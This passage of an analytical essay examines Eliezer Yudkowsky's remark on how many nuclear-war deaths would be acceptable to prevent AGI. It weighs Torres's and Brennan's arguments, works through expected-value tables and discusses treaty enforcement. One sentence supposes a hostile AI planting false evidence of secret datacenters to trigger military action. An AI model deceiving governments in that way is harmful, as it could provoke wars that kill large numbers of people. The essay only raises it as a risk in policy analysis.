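Mowshowitz attributed the more shocking remarks to Yudkowsky's habit of answering whatever people ask him. He compared the people questioning Yudkowsky online to ChatGPT users who try one prompt after another until they get an ugly response. Nobody would look good under such questioning. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone would look worse, because on that view some hypothetical questions leave only dreadful options, and answering honestly means picking one. Yudkowsky joked that if he ever failed to answer an absurd hypothetical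 honestly he would "immediately lose all my magic powers".

This explains why Yudkowsky answered, but the answer is no less revealing. If he feels bound to answer honestly, his answers are better evidence of his views than a politician's answers are of theirs. The question about acceptable deaths also wasn't absurd, given that it came only days after the op-ed.

Even granting Yudkowsky's view of AI, Mowshowitz thought at least two of the answers were "importantly incorrect and importantly unwise to say", and others were correct but unwise. He would have left many of the questions unanswered and kept the two notorious sentences out of the op-ed. He chose not to quote the worst examples, so it is unclear whether he counted the tweet about survivors among them.

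### Brennan's answer to Torres

Brennan replies to Torres directly in the magazine Asterisk, addressing the broader charge that thought experiments popular among rationalists and longtermists make these groups dangerous. Brennan never mentions the tweet or the calculation based on it, and nobody else appears to have published a reply to that part of Torres's case.

Torres's evidence includes Yudkowsky's argument that it would be better to torture one person than to let specks of dust get into the eyes of more people than there are atoms in the universe. Brennan replies that moral philosophers have always used repugnant cases to find out where their principles break down. For example, they ask whether to save one child or ten embryos from a burning building, and nobody thinks they want the building to burn. According to Brennan, longtermist philosophers generally treat arguments for killing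 people to reduce the risk of extinction very slightly as paradoxes to be solved. Many people in these movements talk of "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they refuse to follow an argument beyond a certain point. Brennan's reason for doing this is that human reasoning is fallible, so a person who concludes that a genocide is justified is far more likely to have made a mistake than to be right.

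Brennan admits that nobody has a principled account of where to stop, and that the danger comes from rationalists' and effective altruists' unusual willingness to act on some of their philosophical conclusions. This makes the tweet a harder case than the dust specks, because Yudkowsky was answering a question about a policy he wanted governments to adopt. The point at which he would stop was close to human extinction, and Brennan's argument from fallibility might have given him reason to stop much earlier.

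Brennan says that Yudkowsky's reasoning about nuclear risk is "no different from calculations" that policymakers have made since 1945. Almost anything one nuclear power does to another affects the chance of war. Helping Ukraine may make a Russian nuclear attack more likely, but Brennan does not think NATO should therefore have refused to help. This is a good answer to anyone who finds it monstrous to run any risk of nuclear war for the sake of something else. It is a weaker defence of the tweet, because a government can arm Ukraine without saying that it would accept any number of deaths short of extinction.

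Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan can't see how governments would enforce it without threatening military force, and complains of a lack of "intellectual honesty about the costs". Yudkowsky had said much the same of his own critics. In 2025, Torres called for a permanent ban without settling how to enforce it.

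## Testing both readings against the words, the numbers and the later record

### A limit on deaths

The question was how many people are "allowed" to die, and Yudkowsky's answer began, "There should be enough survivors". Someone who only wanted to rank nuclear war above extinction could have said that a war with any survivors is better than a catastrophe with none, without using "should" or giving a minimum. Yudkowsky was setting a limit on how many deaths would be acceptable.

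A person can set a limit without recommending that anyone go near it. If a surgeon said that a patient could survive losing a litre of blood, nobody would take that as advice to drain a litre. But it matters whether the surgeon has also recommended the operation. Yudkowsky had just recommended a policy that could end in a nuclear war, and the questioner had that policy in mind, so the natural reading is that he was saying how many deaths the policy could cause before it stopped being worthwhile. But the policy called only for risking war, so neither text on its own is an argument for eight billion deaths.

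A defender could also point out that Yudkowsky gave only a necessary condition. He ruled out wars that leave too few people, but didn't say he would accept every war that leaves enough. This is logically correct but not very convincing, because someone who asks for a maximum and receives one will assume there is no lower maximum, and Yudkowsky didn't hint at one.

Yudkowsky has other kinds of limits, such as the taboo on nuclear first use. A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* reports that some people asked whether he was saying terrorism would be worth it if it could stop AI. Yudkowsky denied saying so and linked to an essay on why ends don't justify means among humans. In his own text he warned against being "overeager to throw away all limits and sense". The tweet is therefore a poor guide to which methods he would accept, even if it is the only place he put a limit on deaths.

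### Counting only people now alive

Torres thinks the limit reveals a utopian motive, while a defender might say that Yudkowsky wanted as many people as possible to live. A simple, illustrative calculation can test the defender's version. Suppose one option is a nuclear war that is certain to happen and certain to prevent AGI. The other is to let companies build AGI, which kills everyone with probability *p* and otherwise kills nobody. Only the 8.054 billion people alive in 2023 count, and each counts equally.

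If *S* people survive the war, the war is the less bad choice when *S* is greater than (1 − *p*) × 8.054 billion, the average number who would survive AGI. Equivalently, *p* must be greater than 1 − *S* / 8.054 billion.

| Survivors of the war | The war is less bad if the probability of AI extinction exceeds |
|---|---|
| 40,000 | 99.9995% |
| 400,000 | 99.995% |
| 80.5 million | 99% |
| 403 million | 95% |
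| 3.05 billion | 62% |

The top row uses the higher estimate of a viable population, the one Torres subtracted, and the second allows ten times as many people for Yudkowsky's "room to spare". Yudkowsky's forecasts are high, but lower than either row requires. Torres says Yudkowsky puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 95 percent, and TIME reported after the op-ed that he put it at 99 percent. At 99 percent, the war would have to leave about 2,000 times as many survivors as the estimate in the top row, and at 95 percent about 10,000 times as many.

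By asking for a population that could reproduce, Yudkowsky showed that he cared about later generations, whatever odds of extinction he had in mind. Perhaps he was treating extinction by AI as certain. In that case any survivors would be better than none, even a thousand people too old to have children. If he had cared only about the survivors themselves, he would have had no reason to ask that they be able to reproduce.

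The bottom row supports his defenders much better. It describes a war that kills five billion people, the toll estimated in a study of nuclear war between the United States and Russia that Torres had cited in June 2023. Someone who put the probability of AI extinction above 62 percent could prefer even that war for the sake of people now alive. Yudkowsky's forecast is well above 62 percent, so he needs to appeal to future generations only to justify a much deadlier war.

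The example favours the war because it assumes that nobody builds AGI afterwards. One LessWrong commenter complained that people were treating a nuclear war as a reset button for the risk from AI. The survivors might still build AGI, and the commenter expected countries to find it harder to cooperate after a war. People might also come to hate the word "alignment" more than they now hate "eugenics" if the war had been fought over AI alignment. If the survivors had an even chance of dying from AI later, the war would have to leave 805 million of them in the table's 95 percent case, twice the number listed.

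### How much the future has to count

So the limit in the tweet requires some concern for people who don't exist yet, and the same arithmetic shows how much. If the loss of all later generations is as bad as the deaths of *V* people now alive, then with 40,000 survivors and a 95 percent probability of AI extinction, the war is less bad when 40,000 + *V* is greater than 0.05 × (8.054 billion + *V*). This holds when *V* is above about 424 million.

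This is so little that a person could accept Yudkowsky's limit while valuing all later human history at less than the lives of everyone in the European Union. If the war also ruined a quarter of that history's value, the figure would rise to about 575 million, still only 7 percent of the people alive.

At lower probabilities, the future has to count for much more. At 10 percent, it would have to count for about 72 billion present lives, nine times the world's population. At one in a million, the chance in Häggström's story about Germany, it would have to count for eight quadrillion. Only someone using numbers like Bostrom's could accept the loss of nearly everyone to remove a risk that small. Torres is right to fear that reasoning, but a person with Yudkowsky's forecast can reach the limit in the tweet without it. Someone who believes Bostrom's numbers would accept the same limit at almost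 any odds, so the tweet is compatible with both views.

Many people who have no interest in posthumans care about the future at least this much. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument for doing so near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people in the world.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

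Everyone agrees that the second is worse than the first and the third worse than the second. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for at least another billion years, so if 1 percent of people survived, almost all of human history could still be ahead. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater, since it accounts for nearly all the deaths.

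Parfit thought that people with quite different values could agree with him. Utilitarians would point to all the happiness that extinction would prevent. Others might care more about the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world. Neither reason depends on uploading minds into computers or replacing *Homo sapiens*, and he was thinking of time on Earth.

Longtermists often cite the passage, so Torres could rightly answer that Parfit belongs to the same tradition. But that makes it harder to infer a desire for a techno-utopia from a wish for humanity to continue, because Parfit defended the wish without appealing to a techno-utopia. "Reaching the stars" does go beyond what Parfit's argument needed, and it suggests that Yudkowsky hoped for more than survival.

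Parfit was also only comparing outcomes, and did not propose starting the second war to prevent the third. In today's world, the second war would leave about 80 million people alive. Yudkowsky went further than Parfit by accepting far fewer survivors and by answering a question about a policy.

### A risk of war against a risk of extinction

The calculations so far assume that the war is certain, just as the tweet's question presented the deaths as certain. In the op-ed, Yudkowsky had asked governments to accept "some risk" of war, and the calculations for a risk are very different.

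A policy that carries a 10 percent chance of a war killing five billion people would cause 500 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). If the policy also lowered the probability of AI extinction by ten percentage points, say from 95 to 85 percent, it would save about 805 million expected lives. The net gain would be about 305 million expected lives, counting only people now alive. This slightly understates the gain, since some of the people killed in the war would otherwise have died because of AI.

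For every percentage point of war risk, the policy has to remove about 0.62 points of extinction risk. A person can therefore defend the op-ed without accepting the limit in the tweet or valuing the future at all. But they have to show that the policy would lower the risk from AI by enough, which is the op-ed's weakest point.

Soon after it appeared, a member of the effective altruism forum argued that threatening nuclear-armed countries would make war more likely and do nothing to stop AI. In the critic's example, Xi Jinping decides that AI is an imminent threat to humanity and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will launch airstrikes on datacenters in Silicon Valley. The critic gave the United States a less than 1 percent chance of obeying. Americans would suspect a bluff and expect more ultimatums from China and others if this one worked.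 They would probably hide their datacenters and speed up AI research, with less attention to safety, hoping to find a defence against nuclear weapons. At the deadline, China would either back down, having achieved nothing, or attack and perhaps start a nuclear war.

The critic allowed that the proposal might make sense for someone as sure of extinction as Yudkowsky, and wrote for readers who thought it less likely. The critic didn't need to concede this, because even someone certain that AI will kill everyone has no reason to make a threat that won't work. Suppose a threat has a 1 percent chance of success, and success would eliminate a 95 percent risk of extinction. The threat would save about 77 million lives in expectation. But if it also made a war that kills five billion people about 1.5 percentage points more likely, the expected deaths from that war would cancel out the gain.

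But Yudkowsky wanted the major powers to agree first and to apply the same rules to themselves, which is very different from a lone ultimatum to the leading AI power. The critic knew this, and replied that a nuclear-armed country that refused to join would put everyone back in the same position. But the danger depends on which country refuses. Yudkowsky's example in 2023 was Russia, which has enough weapons to fight the war in the five-billion estimate. His example in 2026 was North Korea, which has far fewer and would be facing the United States and China together. A war with North Korea could still be horrific, but it would probably kill far fewer people, and North Korea would have less hope that the other side would give way.

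Sam Winter-Levy, who studies nuclear deterrence, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that once both sides have nuclear weapons, the result of a confrontation depends less on who is stronger than on who cares more about the outcome and will run the greater risk. This generally limits how far one nuclear state can coerce another. Governments that sincerely expected to die would care about the outcome as much as anyone can, which helps Yudkowsky's case. But a government that thought AGI was harmless and vital to its survival might care just as much, and then neither side would back down.

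The critic also thought that a world frightened enough to risk a war over AI would have better options. It could impose sanctions, cut off a country's chips and internet access, or spend trillions on making AI safe. With so many people working on the problem, extinction would become less likely and the case for risking a war would weaken. A hostile AI might also exploit the policy by planting false evidence of secret datacenters in Russia, much as mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons preceded the 2003 invasion. Yudkowsky would accept sanctions and diplomacy as earlier steps. He and the critic disagree about what to do when those fail, and the critic's only answer was a preference for not bombing anyone.

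In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky draws hope from the control of nuclear weapons. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building them. But the United States and the Soviet Union, although they hated each other, cooperated to limit their spread because neither wanted a nuclear war. This is a good precedent for cooperation between rivals but a weaker one for airstrikes, since, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noted, countries never signed an agreement to attack states outside the system. A new nuclear state also doesn't threaten to kill everyone on Earth by itself, so Yudkowsky could argue that his case calls for stricter enforcement, though that again depends on governments sharing his forecast.

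### What Yudkowsky and his institute have said since

Yudkowsky still supports the policy he proposed in 2023. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares wrote that the allied powers should destroy a forbidden datacenter by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional strikes, even if its owner threatened to respond with nuclear weapons. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) discusses how the United States, China and other countries should band together to stop superintelligence. Yudkowsky said he would call *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty, and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death" (quoted in The Decoder, *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*).

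The book's online resources include a draft treaty from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky summarises the draft as putting all the specialised chips used to grow or run large AIs into a limited number of datacenters under international supervision. This is broader than the op-ed's limits on training because it also covers running existing systems.

Yudkowsky's wording on nuclear risk has become more careful. The op-ed ranked preventing extinction above preventing "a full nuclear exchange". In 2026, he wants the great powers to convey that they are "more terrified of machine superintelligence killing everyone" than reluctant to use military force. He still gives no figure for the risk of nuclear retaliation or for the number of deaths that would be too many. He also says TIME gave him only one day to write the op-ed, though he thought he had worded the sentence about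 airstrikes quite carefully.

In 2026 Yudkowsky gives the same reason for enforcement as he did in the op-ed, and it does not involve space. The allies would act out of terror for their own lives and their children's, and he ends by hoping to save everyone, including Sam Altman.

Other statements support Torres's account of what Yudkowsky hopes for in the long run. In a 2024 footnote that Torres quotes in Truthdig, MIRI wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential". Someone could agree for the sake of medicine or science, but Yudkowsky has described a more specific hope. In a conversation that Torres quotes, he spoke of "a glorious transhumanist future" and of "beings of light having lots of fun" in computers powered by the Sun. He said this was "always the point" for people who had been in the field a long time.

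This is much closer to the future Torres describes than anything in the tweet, and it makes their reading of "the stars" more plausible than the words alone do. It doesn't show that Yudkowsky would kill people to bring that future about. Torres emphasizes his suggestion that one might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave the planet as a park. But earlier in the same passage, Yudkowsky saw a case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without any upgrades to their brains, so he seems to have imagined them living somewhere else. His remark about sacrificing humanity for superintelligences is more damaging because he accepted that trade outright, though only as a hypothetical. A nuclear war to stop AI would be a different trade, since it would delay the beings of light, perhaps for centuries.

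Yudkowsky has withdrawn one remark about nuclear weapons. On a podcast before the op-ed, he wondered aloud how the world could get to a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a GPU cluster. VICE's claim that he wanted to threaten countries with nuclear attack was wrong about the op-ed, but it was close to what he had said on the podcast. After the op-ed, he wrote that he had been speaking off the cuff and picturing a world that had already survived, without thinking through how to get there. A commenter on the 2026 essay quotes his retraction: "I recant and apologize for that phrasing and example".

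No similar statement about the tweet has turned up, so it is unclear whether he still thinks a viable reproductive population would be enough.
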